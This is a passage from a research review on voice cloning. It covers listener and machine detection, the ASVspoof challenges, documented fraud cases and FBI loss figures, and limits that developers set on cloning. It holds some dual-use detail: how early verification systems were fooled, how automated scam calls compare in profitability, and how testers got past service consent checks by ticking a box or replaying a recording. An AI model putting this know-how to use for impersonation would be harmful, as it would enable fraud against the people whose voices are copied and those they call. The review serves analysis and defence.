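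*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested whether clones can sound more human than real people, as some artificial faces look more real than photographs. The researchers took 40 speakers from a research database and cloned each with ElevenLabs from about four minutes of speech. They also made 40 voices with no real counterpart by choosing a gender, age and accent. Fifty British residents took part in each of three experiments. The table shows how often participants labelled each kind of voice as human.

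| Voices in the experiment | Human recordings | Clones | Invented voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and invented | 81% | not included | 41% |
| Human and clones | 62% | 58% | not included |
| All three | 72% | 70% | 39% |

The clones sounded about as human as real people. Neither difference between clones and recordings was statistically significant. The invented voices were much easier to identify as artificial, so the clones' realism may come from copying a real person's habits of speech.

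All three experiments used the same human recordings, but listeners accepted 81% of them as real when the alternative was an invented voice and only 62% when it was a clone. Naturalness scores depend on the other voices in a test for the same reason. The result also suggests that good clones make people doubt real voices.

Lavan and colleagues removed background noise, breaths and hesitations from all the clips, and regenerated clones that had audible faults. Real voices therefore lost some signs that might have identified them as human. Barrington and colleagues' clips kept more of these signs, which may be one reason their listeners did better.

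Before mentioning artificial voices to listeners, Lavan and colleagues also asked them how trustworthy each voice sounded. The invented voices scored 58 out of 100 and the human ones 54, although the invented voices later proved the least realistic. People may trust a voice even if it doesn't sound perfectly human.

Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on the same recordings and clones. Each person heard 20 real voices and 20 clones once. They told real voices from clones correctly 54% of the time, and real faces from artificial ones 65% of the time. People who were good at judging faces were not noticeably better at judging voices.

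Listeners were almost as confident when they were wrong about a voice as when they were right, averaging 3.7 and 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Many said they had listened for inflection, but this did not make them more accurate. Those who said they had listened for breathing were slightly more accurate. This is weak evidence that breathing is a useful clue, because it was the only one of eight clues linked to accuracy, and Lavan and colleagues had tried to remove the breaths from these recordings.

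Ivory and colleagues think experiments that ask listeners whether a voice is real or artificial probably overstate how often people would notice a fake in ordinary life. People tend to assume that what they hear is genuine unless something makes them suspicious, and being asked the question already makes them suspicious.

### Familiar voices and telephone calls

The evidence is mixed on whether people can detect a copy of a voice they know. In the experiment mentioned earlier, people distinguished their own voices from synthetic versions with 87% accuracy. However, *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* cites a study in which participants heard a clone of a professor they knew and judged it correctly in only 37% of cases. The two studies used different tests and software, and students may know a lecturer's voice less well than a relative would.

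In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. The strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings. People who knew the voices rated the clones lower than the recordings or about the same, and they gave higher ratings to clones that sounded more like the original person. Participants weren't asked to spot fakes, but the results suggest that people who know a voice notice when a clone differs slightly from it.

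Public figures' voices are also familiar, but listeners know them only from broadcasts. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes five experiments with 2,215 participants, using fabricated political speeches. Participants found the same fakes harder to recognise with synthetic audio than with a voice actor's impersonation.

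Training has so far done little to improve listeners' accuracy. In the study by Mai and colleagues, hearing examples helped only slightly. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026) reports that after brief training, listeners' brains responded differently to real and artificial voices, but their answers did not become more accurate. The brain seems to register the acoustic differences without the listener being able to use them.

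*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) comes closest to a victim's situation because its clips imitate scam calls. Participants classified 6 of the 16 clips correctly on average, or 37.5%. Those who had been taught about phishing did no better than chance either, with 9.6 mistakes in 16. The 37.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the study's other finding that participants had almost no ability to tell the two kinds of voice apart and a mild tendency to answer "human". If half the clips were artificial, such people would get about half the answers right, so 37.5% would require a very uneven set of clips and a much stronger tendency to answer "human". The study therefore supports the conclusion that people do badly with scam calls, but not that they do worse than chance.

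These experiments also did not test voices at telephone sound quality. Barrington and colleagues played audio at 44,000 samples per second and Lavan and colleagues at 22,050, whereas an ordinary phone call carries about 8,000. A phone line removes the highest frequencies, along with any traces of synthesis they contain, and people expect calls to sound imperfect. Both effects would probably make clones harder to recognise.

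### Why a poor imitation fooled speaker verification

Copied voices fooled machines long before they fooled people. In *On the Security of HMM-Based Speaker Verification Systems Against Imposture*, Masuko, Hitotsumatsu and colleagues (1999) tested a speaker verification system that compared a caller's speech with a stored model of the customer's voice. The system asked for a new sentence each time so that an old recording would not work.

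The researchers used ten Japanese men as customers and ten others as impostors. The system accepted none of the impostors but rejected 7% to 10% of the customers' own attempts. The researchers then trained an HMM voice for each customer on one, three or five of his sentences, filling in missing sounds from models of the other men. When the voices were trained on a single sentence, the system accepted more than 70% of the synthetic speech.

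The synthesiser used noise as the source for every sound, including vowels, so the voice had no pitch and probably resembled a whisper. When the researchers left out the dynamic features that smooth the curves, the speech sounded much worse, but the system still often accepted it.

The system did respond to the customer's voice, since it never accepted synthetic speech from a model trained only on other men. It failed because it measured almost exactly what the synthesiser produced. For each recording, it calculated:

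L = log P(O | customer) − log P(O | everyone)

O is the sequence of spectral measurements from the recording. The first term is the probability of O under the customer's model, and the second is its probability under a model of all the customers. The system accepted the caller if L was above a threshold.

Suppose each frame is one number. In this invented example, the customer's model has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the general model has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.

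| Source of the frame | Value | Score L |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, first frame | 4 | 2.2 |
| Customer, second frame | 2 | 0.7 |
| HMM voice of the customer | 3 | 1.8 |
| Another person | −1 | −7.2 |

The HMM voice outputs the customer's average, which is what the verification system tests for, so it scores higher than the customer's own frames do on average (1.8 compared with about 1.4). The averaging that made HMM speech sound muffled to people did no harm here and may have helped. King gives the same explanation for early verification systems in general, which used statistical models of spectral measurements much like those in the synthesisers.

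Masuko and colleagues acknowledged that their test favoured the impostor, since both systems used the same list of phonemes, but they still concluded that such systems were not secure enough.

In the table, the customer's score jumps from 2.2 to 0.7 between frames, while the HMM voice's score stays near 1.8. This difference could also help detect synthetic speech. In *A robust speaker verification system against imposture*, Satoh, Masuko and colleagues (2001) measured how much the probability changed from one frame to the next and classified speech as synthetic if it changed too little.

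A detector of this kind relies on a weakness of one synthesis method. Speech made by joining recordings lacks that weakness because it varies as much as natural speech, and researchers had already tried to fool speaker verification with it. In *Deliberate imposture*, Genoud and Chollet (1999) cut phonemes from a person's recorded sentences and joined them to form that person's password. They objected that most tests of verification used impostors who were not really trying.

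### The ASVspoof challenges

Spoofing means presenting synthetic, converted or replayed speech to a verification system as if it were genuine. Since 2015, the ASVspoof series of challenges has compared detectors on shared data, much as the Blizzard Challenge compares synthesisers. The table draws on King's history of the series. Its counts of synthesis systems for 2019 and 2021 come from *BreathNet* (2026), which introduces a newer detector.

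| Edition | Teams | Speech to detect | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 16 | Text-to-speech and voice conversion | Near-perfect on known systems, very poor on one unseen text-to-speech system |
| 2017 | 49 | Replayed recordings | Accidental clues in the data made some of the task trivial |
| 2019 | 63 | 19 synthesis and conversion systems, 13 of them absent from the training data, and replayed recordings | The best entry combined several detectors |
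| 2021 | 54 | About 100 systems in the deepfake task, with compressed audio | No deepfake detector worked well on unseen methods |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024) | 54 | 32 attacks, 16 of them only in the final test | Most entries beat the best of 2021 |

The text-to-speech system that defeated the 2015 detectors was probably a unit selection voice. That would fit King's explanation that the detectors had learned small signal-processing traces of the systems in their training data. Parametric vocoders leave such traces in every frame. Unit selection joins recordings without a vocoder, so the speech is unnatural only at the joins, and a detector trained on vocoded speech would have learned little about those.

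How natural a voice sounds to people is a poor guide to how easily software can detect it. HMM speech sounded buzzy and was easy to detect once researchers had examples of it. But software could mistake a unit selection voice with obvious bad joins for a genuine one, because it consisted of a real person's speech. A very lifelike neural voice can contain a trace that software can detect but listeners cannot hear.

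Later rounds showed how easily detectors learn the wrong clues. In the 2017 data, some recordings contained stretches of perfect digital silence, which revealed whether they were genuine. In 2021, almost all the detectors relied on clues in the non-speech parts of recordings, which reflected how the organisers had prepared the files more than the voices themselves.

That year's round also added a deepfake task, according to the evaluation plan, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021). Two other tasks concerned attacks on speaker verification, but the new one had no verification system and required detectors only to decide whether speech was fake. Its measure was the equal error rate (EER), which is a detector's error rate when it is adjusted to miss fakes as often as it rejects genuine speech. At an EER of 5%, the detector accepts 5 in 100 fakes and rejects 5 in 100 genuine recordings.

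*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the next round, which was designed to be more realistic. Earlier editions used genuine speech from about 100 people, recorded in a soundproof, echo-free room. The new one drew on recordings that more than 4,000 people had made with their own varied equipment. The organisers trimmed the silence from the beginnings and ends of the test recordings, put many of them through telephone or music compression, and included some fakes that contributors had altered to mislead detectors. The synthesis systems ranged from recent neural ones to a unit selection voice and MaryTTS, which had a unit selection entry in the 2016 Blizzard Challenge.

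The organisers also tested the fakes against a modern speaker verification system. Its equal error rate was 5% when distinguishing customers from other people, but much higher when distinguishing customers from most of the synthetic attacks. This is because developers now train cloning systems to reproduce the characteristics that identify a speaker, and sometimes build them from verification software, as Google did in 2018. The synthesiser and verifier sharing a statistical model is no longer the reason.

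Verification software may accept copies that people would reject. Tang and Groh compared their listeners' answers with similarity scores from eleven speech models, six of them trained to recognise speakers. Among pairs of recordings with high scores, listeners were less likely to hear the same person in a clone and a real recording than in two real recordings. They suggest that a bank's system could use a model of human judgements as a second check, because it would reject some clones that ordinary verification accepts.

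### Fakes from new systems

After the 2021 round, researchers reduced error rates by taking large models already trained on a lot of ordinary speech and training them further on fakes. ASVspoof 5 allowed this in one of its two conditions, and King reports that it reduced errors dramatically. Their original training covers far more kinds of genuine speech than a challenge can supply, so these models may be less likely to classify a real recording as fake because it was made with an unfamiliar microphone.

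Current research detectors of this type have EERs of about 5% on unseen systems. *QBFF* (2026) reports a detector with an EER of 4.71% on the ASVspoof 5 test, whose 16 attacks were all missing from the training data, and 4.74% on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake clips from the internet. Adding a new component lowered the EER on In-the-Wild to 3.97% but raised it on ASVspoof 5 to 5.44%.

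Commercial detectors have much lower rates on the ASVspoof 5 data. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) gives an EER of 0.14% for its own detector and cites an academic leaderboard where four competitors score between 0.38% and 0.79%. During the 2024 challenge, the company Reality Defender had an EER of 5.5%. The comparison is loose because the leaderboard does not document which part of the data it uses. More importantly, companies can train on any speech they like, including speech from the same synthesis systems. If they have done so, the low rates show how well the detectors handle fakes from systems included in their training, not from new ones.

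*Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) describes an entry to another contest. Its detector, trained on the SpoofCeleb collection, had an EER of only 0.16% on test recordings from the same collection. The full system, which also checked the speaker's identity, did far worse on data from ASVspoof 5 and a 2022 challenge. Its developers attribute this to unfamiliar attacks and recording conditions, and they recommend more varied training data.

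Background sound can be as difficult for detectors as a new synthesis method. ADD, a Chinese challenge in 2022, mixed high-quality fakes with noise and music, and the best EERs were above 20%. Recordings in which only part of the speech was fake were much easier to detect, with the best EERs below 5%. King considers unseen synthesis methods one of the two fundamental problems of detection. The other is that every detector labels some genuine speech as fake.

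### One fake call in 10,000

Suppose a company receives a million calls and one in 10,000, or 100 in total, uses a synthetic voice. A detector with a 1% error rate on both fake and genuine calls would catch 99 of the fakes but also flag 9,999 genuine calls. Fewer than one in 100 flagged calls would be fake.

The next table repeats the calculation with other error rates from this section. The rates come from tests, and the example optimistically assumes that they would hold for real calls.

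| Who checks the calls | Fakes caught, of 100 | Genuine calls flagged | Flagged calls that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listener as accurate as those of Barrington and colleagues | 61 | about 326,000 | 0.02% |
| A detector with a 5% error rate | 95 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| A detector with a 1% error rate | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| A detector with a 0.14% error rate | about 100 | about 1,400 | 7% |

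Even with the best detector in the table, 14 of every 15 flagged calls are genuine. When the listener judges a voice artificial, the chance that the call is fake rises only from 0.01% to 0.02%.

This problem is hard to see in test data because so many of the recordings are fake, about 80% in the main ASVspoof 5 test. The EER measures the two kinds of error separately, so it doesn't depend on this proportion and doesn't show how often an alert will be right.

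Wang and colleagues ranked the ASVspoof 5 detectors by a weighted error score that assumes 5% of recordings are fake and counts an accepted fake as ten times as bad as a rejected genuine recording. Out of a million recordings, a detector with a 1% error rate on both kinds would accept 500 of the 50,000 fakes and reject 9,500 of the 950,000 genuine recordings. Its weighted total would be 14,500, compared with 500,000 for accepting every recording.

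The result reverses if one call in 10,000 is fake. The same detector's cost is 10 for the missed fake and 9,999 for the rejected genuine calls, while accepting every call would cost only 1,000. Using the detector to reject calls would be ten times worse than having none. It would be worthwhile only if a successful fake did at least 100 times as much harm as turning away a genuine caller. That may well be true for a large bank transfer, but not for a question about opening hours.

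An operator can also set the detector to flag fewer genuine calls, but it will then miss more fakes. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could flag at most about one genuine call in 10,000. An EER does not show how many fakes a detector would still catch at that setting.

Choosing the setting is also difficult because the operator has to do it before the new fakes arrive. The EER avoids this problem by using the correct answers to find the balance point afterwards. *WeDefense* (2026) adjusted detectors on the development data of ASVspoof 5 and then applied them to the final test, which contained different attacks. On a cost scale where accepting everything scores 1, the better detector's cost rose from 0.047 to 0.224. A weaker detector's cost rose from 0.283 to 0.723, so it lost most of its benefit when the fakes changed.

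## What harm have copied voices done, and how much of it depends on naturalness?

Criminals have used copied voices mainly for fraud, and a political consultant used one to discourage people from voting. Confirmed cases are few, although some involved millions of dollars, and nobody has a reliable total for voice cloning alone. It is unclear how much of the harm depends on lifelike speech, because the same scams worked before anyone could easily copy a private person's voice, and many still work without a copied voice.

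The evidence that the voice was synthetic varies a great deal from case to case.

| Case | Loss | Who says the voice was synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Robocall imitating President Biden, January 2024 | No money | The consultant who commissioned it, and US regulators |
| Engineering firm Arup, Hong Kong, 2024 | HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) | Hong Kong police; the fakes included video |
| Italy's defence minister, February 2025 | Nearly €1 million, which police later froze | Judicial sources in Milan |
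| Managing partner of a law firm, February 2026 | $108 million | A press report |
| Kidnapping call in Martinez, California, May 2026 | $5,400 | The victim |
| Sheriff's office in Osceola County, Florida, October 2026 | None reported | The sheriff |

### Relatives in trouble

The Martinez case shows how these calls work and why they are hard to confirm. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes how a stranger told Deborah Del Mastro that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He played what sounded like the daughter crying and apologising, then cut the voice off and gave the orders himself. Del Mastro followed them for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. When her daughter was not at the grocery store where the caller had promised to release her, Del Mastro phoned her and found that she had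 been at work the whole time.

Del Mastro was sure she had heard her daughter. The police are investigating, but Arshad mentions no confirmation that the caller used AI. An actor or a recording of someone else sobbing might also have fooled her. Crying changes a voice, and a frightened parent who hears a few phrases over the phone may imagine a resemblance. Few people record their calls, so investigators often have no audio to test.

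Calls of this kind are older than voice cloning. By 2012, US authorities were warning about the "grandparent scam", in which a caller pretends to be a grandchild who needs money for bail or a hospital bill. The caller sometimes says "Grandma?" and waits for the victim to supply a name. Statistical systems could adapt to a new speaker by then, but scammers had no website where they could upload a recording to clone a voice.

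### Executives and officials

Cases involving well-known people and companies are better documented, probably because the victims have lawyers and the sums interest prosecutors. In February 2025, callers asked some of Italy's richest people for money to free journalists supposedly kidnapped in the Middle East. They used an AI-generated voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, according to judicial sources quoted in ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025). Two foreign citizens were under investigation. The targets included Giorgio Armani and Patrizio Bertelli of Prada, but StratNews Global reports that only Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, was believed to have paid. Reuters' *Italian businessman loses €1m to scammers using AI-generated voice* (2025) says that police found his money in a foreign account and froze it.

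Besides the cloned voice, the deception included several rounds of calls from people posing as Crosetto's staff and a false promise that the Bank of Italy would repay the money, according to the AI Incident Database. A defence ministry official said that the minister's voice "was played back", which suggests a recording rather than a live conversation. The targets immediately found many of the calls suspicious. The database refers only to the "apparent use of AI", even though police and prosecutors were involved.

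In the Arup case, a finance worker in Hong Kong joined a video call with people who seemed to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Hong Kong police said all of them were fakes. The loss was 25 times Moratti's, but the worker saw faces as well as hearing voices, so the effect of the voices alone can't be determined from this case.

Two cases from 2026 have weaker evidence. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice*, reports that swindlers left a Florida resident a voicemail in the voice of Steve Moser, an officer at the Osceola County sheriff's office, and used his picture. Sheriff Chris Blackmon said they had cloned the voice. Cole also mentions that a private bank transferred $108 million, the largest loss in the table, after swindlers cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner, but does not say who established that the voice was artificial.

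### The Biden robocall

The best-confirmed case concerned an election rather than theft. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, admitted commissioning the call. The US Federal Communications Commission concluded that the voice was an AI clone and that the call falsely displayed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

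Paul Carpenter, a magician whom Kramer had paid $150, told NBC News that he made the recording in under 20 minutes for about $1. Biden won the primary comfortably as a write-in candidate. Nobody knows how many people stayed home because of the call, and its clearest effect was on regulation.

### What the FBI counted in 2025

Americans can report online fraud to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893,346,472. That is 2.2% of the million complaints IC3 received that year and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in losses. The figures cover every use of AI, including fake pictures, forged documents and chatbots that write messages, so they don't measure voice cloning alone.

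| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All losses of this type | AI-related share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise, including fake requests from executives | 135 | $30.3 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
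| Confidence and romance fraud, including calls from "relatives" | 626 | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Fake job applicants and other employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | $798 million | 0.9% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses. Copied voices play some part in it, since the FBI says swindlers use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives to advertise fake investments. But swindlers also use AI to hold thousands of written conversations at once, and the figures don't separate the losses from these two uses.

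The closest figure for losses to voice cloning is for "distress" scams, in which the FBI says swindlers use cloned voices to imitate a loved one in trouble. Victims reported losing over $5 million to these scams in 2025. It is not clear whether every complaint involved a cloned voice, or how anyone would have known. Even if they all did, the total is less than 0.6% of the AI-related losses and about a fifth of what Arup lost in one case.

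The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" when the information reported contains a reference to AI, which can make the total too high. A complaint from a mother who wrongly believes that a caller cloned her son's voice would count, and so could one from someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading" product. The breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete, because it adds up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million.

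The same definition can make the total too low, because a victim who never suspected a synthetic voice would not mention one. This probably happens in some cases, given how badly listeners did in the experiments on cloned voices. The FBI says that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, because losses to all investment fraud exceeded $8 billion. That doesn't follow, since most of the gap between that figure and the reported AI losses could equally be fraud without AI.

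Many victims also never file a complaint. Arshad cites a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025, more than three times the losses that IC3 recorded for all internet crime. About 12% of the scams in the survey involved AI or a deepfake. However, 12% of $68 billion is not a reliable estimate of losses to AI fraud, because those scams may have been larger or smaller than average, and the 12% also depends on what victims noticed.

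A few very large cases could also change any total. The $108 million transfer that Cole reports is more than three times the AI-related losses to business email compromise in the FBI's figures for a full year. Those figures would not include the transfer, because it occurred in 2026 and involved an Italian bank.

### The case that naturalness was decisive

The simplest argument that the harm depends on naturalness is its timing. In 2001, scientists told The New York Times that synthetic speech was not yet good enough for fraud. In 2010, statistical systems could adapt a voice to a person from six minutes of speech, but a worried parent would probably have noticed the buzz in it. Every case in the table came after neural networks had removed that buzz.

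Neural systems made synthetic voices more natural, but they also made copying a voice quick and cheap. Developers put the tools on websites that anyone could use, and the length of the voice sample required fell from minutes to seconds. Either greater naturalness or easier copying could therefore explain a rise in fraud after 2020.

Victims' accounts of their own decisions are more direct evidence. The Arup worker suspected phishing at first, but put his doubts aside because the people on the call looked and sounded like colleagues he knew. A robotic voice would presumably have confirmed his suspicion. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that people become less guarded when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know.

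Hyun's finding concerns speaker similarity, which is separate from naturalness. The adapted voice of 2010 resembled its speaker but sounded artificial, while a commercial stock voice can sound human without resembling anyone in particular. A scammer posing as the victim's daughter needs both similarity and naturalness, but one posing as a bank employee needs only naturalness, because the customer doesn't know the employee's voice. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, listeners mostly mistook such stock voices for human in six of the eight artificial scam calls.

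### The case for other causes

Impostors who use their own voices still do far more damage than those who use copied ones. In 2025 the FBI received more than 80,000 complaints about fake technical support and government impersonation, with losses of $2.9 billion. Complaints that mentioned AI made up less than 1% of those losses. Victims paid people whose voices they had never heard. In the week of the Florida voicemail, swindlers in Georgia and Pennsylvania also threatened people with arrest or told them they had missed jury duty. Cole notes that the reports from those states do not explicitly mention cloning, only that some callers sounded similar to local officers.

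In several of the documented cases, the copied voice also didn't have to answer questions or stay convincing for long. Del Mastro heard a few phrases, the Florida resident got a voicemail and the voters got a recording. A phone line hides some flaws too, so a voice that would do badly in a Blizzard Challenge might be good enough for ten seconds of sobbing.

In the kidnapping call, the caller seems to have relied largely on pressure. He told Del Mastro not to speak, asked whether anyone was with her and kept her busy for five hours, which delayed the call to her daughter that ended the deception. That tactic works with any voice the victim accepts for a few seconds. The minister's voice failed to persuade most of the businesspeople the callers approached, so a good copy was not sufficient, though some of them may have become suspicious before hearing it.

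The remaining explanation is access, since a swindler no longer needs skill, a studio or the speaker's help. According to Arshad, Consumer Reports researchers easily cloned a voice from publicly available audio with four of the six products they assessed in 2025. The robocall cost about a dollar to record. When each attempt costs almost nothing, a scam can be profitable even if nearly everyone hangs up, so the number of calls may matter more than the quality of each one.

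### Experiments on compliance

These explanations predict different things, and three experiments test parts of them. The first used no cloned voices. Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019), in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, phoned 3,000 staff at Arizona State University over a working week without telling them about the study in advance. Staff heard a recorded message, supposedly from the US tax agency or a payroll office, asking them to type the last four digits of their Social Security number. The researchers noted only whether someone pressed a key, then revealed the experiment.

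The researchers compared ten versions of the call, with 300 people each. Eight used an ordinary speech synthesiser, and two used recordings of a human speaker, one with an American accent and one with an Indian accent. The versions also differed in area code, speaker's gender and story. In one, the phone displayed the name "W-2 Administration", after a US tax form, as if the call came from a known contact. The researchers single out this false caller ID as a factor that significantly increased the number of people who gave their digits.

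This suggests that a trusted name on the screen can matter more than a human voice, but with 300 people per version, the test could have missed a moderate effect. If 5% of those who heard the synthesiser gave their digits, about 10% of those who heard the human recording would have had to do so for the difference to be clearly significant.

The caller's accent may still have mattered. ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019) reports that most survey respondents who had received the tax calls already knew the agency would not phone them like this, and that some found a foreign accent suspicious. Synthetic speech can remove an accent. The cloned voices that Zhou and colleagues tested sounded more native and more authoritative than the speakers they were cloned from, which would help a foreign impostor who wasn't imitating anyone in particular.

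*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* describes a much larger test with modern voices. Its 4,100 participants, representative of American adults online, each judged one recording or transcript. The scams included a credit card warning, a donation request and a plea from a sister in distress. The voices came from six AI systems or from people. Across all the scams, 16.5% of participants said they would comply or were unsure.

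| Scam | Voice | Would comply or unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Sister in distress | Clone made with ElevenLabs | 36.1% |
| Donation | Human | 32.6% |
| Grandmother and police | Human | 24.1% |

The plea in the cloned sister's voice worked best, but the summary gives no figure for the same plea in a voice that wasn't cloned, so the story may explain much of the effect. The participants were also imagining the situation, and most presumably heard a stranger, since cloning the voices of 4,100 people's sisters would have been impractical. If they had heard their own sister's voice, more of them might have complied, or more might have noticed something was wrong. Counting "unsure" as compliance probably overstates how many would pay.

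Compliance depended on the scam's content. The odds of compliance were 5.3 times as high for the sister scam as for the credit card scam, and about three times as high for the donation scam, which used the same five AI voices as the credit card scam. A caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance better than how human the voice sounded, whether listeners thought they were hearing a person or a machine. The researchers conclude that the message and its delivery matter more than a perfect voice.

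That conclusion may go too far. Listeners who found a voice more human also found it more persuasive and trustworthy, so a natural voice may raise compliance by making the caller more persuasive. If so, treating humanness and persuasiveness as competing predictors would hide part of the effect of naturalness. Being persuaded by a caller is also so close to being willing to comply that ratings of persuasiveness were bound to predict willingness well.

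The third experiment, *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), came closest to a real attack. In seven pairs of relatives or friends, one person let the researchers clone their voice, and the other received a call in that voice from the first person's own number. The combination of voice and number was "highly persuasive", and both callers and recipients thought it would work especially well in a family emergency. With 14 participants and no calls from an unknown number, the study could not show whether the voice or the number persuaded the recipients.

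None of these experiments varied the quality of a relative's cloned voice while keeping the story and the caller ID the same, so they can't isolate the effect of naturalness. The evidence so far suggests that a voice has to be good enough to be believed for the first few seconds, and that after that, pressure and a trusted number matter more than further realism. It also suggests that cheap access explains how many people swindlers can reach better than further realism does. These are inferences from three quite different studies, and they fit short calls better than long conversations such as Arup's.

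### When the machine has to hold the conversation

Naturalness may matter more if software takes over the whole call, because the voice then has to respond quickly and sound right for several minutes. The study with 4,100 participants estimates that such calls already earn between $1 and $3 an hour with voices from Gemini, Sesame or ElevenLabs, and lose money with three other systems. Calls made by people at US wages would lose $27 an hour. ElevenLabs would need to run continuously for 226 days to recover an estimated development cost of $16,120, and Sesame would need 655 days. Sesame was the least profitable of the three even though its voice was the most natural, the only one from an AI model that listeners rated statistically level with a real person when no scam was involved.

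Comparing automation with US wages overstates its appeal to many criminals. The FBI describes cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, as largely the work of organised groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run them. To replace these workers, software has to cost less than forced labour. It could still appeal to scammers who have no such workforce or need a fluent speaker of a language their callers don't know.

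## What limits have developers and governments set on voice cloning?

Building a unit selection voice usually required the speaker's cooperation, but a stranger can now clone a voice from a short online video without the speaker finding out. Developers and governments therefore have to enforce consent in other ways, through decisions about releasing models, consent checks, audio watermarks and laws. These measures mostly affect people who use commercial services or whom a court can reach.

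### Which models the public can use

Microsoft and OpenAI at first held back their cloning models. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* describes VALL-E 2, the model claimed to have reached human parity, as purely a research project that the company does not plan to sell or open to the public. It adds that any version for real-world use should confirm that the speaker approves and should include a detector for synthetic speech.

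In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that copies a voice from 15 seconds of speech. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes OpenAI's decision to preview the model without releasing it widely. A small group of partners had to get each speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let their own users create voices. These limits also restrict a technology that helps patients. Doctors at one partner, a hospital group linked to Brown University, used a video made for a school project to restore the voice of a young woman who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour.

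OpenAI and Microsoft now sell voice cloning to customers they have vetted. OpenAI offers cloning from recordings only to eligible customers, who can each make up to 20 voices. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) announced a separate model that copies a voice from 5 to 60 seconds of audio. Customers must apply for access and then upload a recorded statement of consent from the speaker, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026). Microsoft says that "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible" with this system, but only an outside test could confirm that.

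Anyone who fails these checks can use a free model instead. Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, offers a downloadable model that clones a voice from three seconds of speech, as VALL-E did. Its Qwen3-TTS family was trained on more than 5 million hours of speech, over 80 times as much as VALL-E was. The programmer Simon Willison noted its open release in January 2026 (Willison, in *Qwen3-TTS Family is Now Open Sourced*), three years after Microsoft described VALL-E. Other free models, such as F5-TTS, had appeared by 2024, so Microsoft's restraint delayed public access to voice cloning by less than three years.

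Microsoft also tried to withdraw a model it had released. On 25 August 2025 it published VibeVoice-TTS, which can generate 90 minutes of conversation between up to four speakers. The developers had built in a spoken disclaimer and an inaudible watermark. Eleven days later, Microsoft announced on the project's page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not describe the misuse.

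The withdrawal had little practical effect because users had already copied the code, and developers can't recall copies of an open model the way they can close an account. One community version lets people train the model further on a new voice. Microsoft has disabled the online trial, but its project page still links to the model's weights, the numbers learned in training.

The French company Mistral published Voxtral TTS in March 2026 but left voice cloning out of the downloadable version. That version speaks in 20 ready-made voices, and Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* directs anyone who wants another voice to the company's own service. According to vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide for people who run the model themselves, the public weights omit the encoder that turns a voice sample into numbers the model can use, so an attempt to clone a voice ends in an error message. This is a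 firmer barrier than a setting, because a user would have to build the encoder. Mistral stopped recommending Voxtral TTS for new projects on 31 October 2026 and named a successor, according to Mistral's *Voxtral TTS*.

### How services check consent

In early 2025, Consumer Reports, an American non-profit organisation that tests products, tried to clone an employee's voice with six commercial services, using audio that was already public, as an impostor would. The table combines *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), the Senate testimony of the organisation's technology policy director, with a news report by NBC Miami.

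| Service | Check on consent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | The customer ticks a box or makes a similar promise | The researchers cloned the voice easily |
| Resemble AI | The customer records the voice live | The researchers played a recording from a computer |
| Descript | The speaker records a set statement | Hard to fake without a clone from another service |

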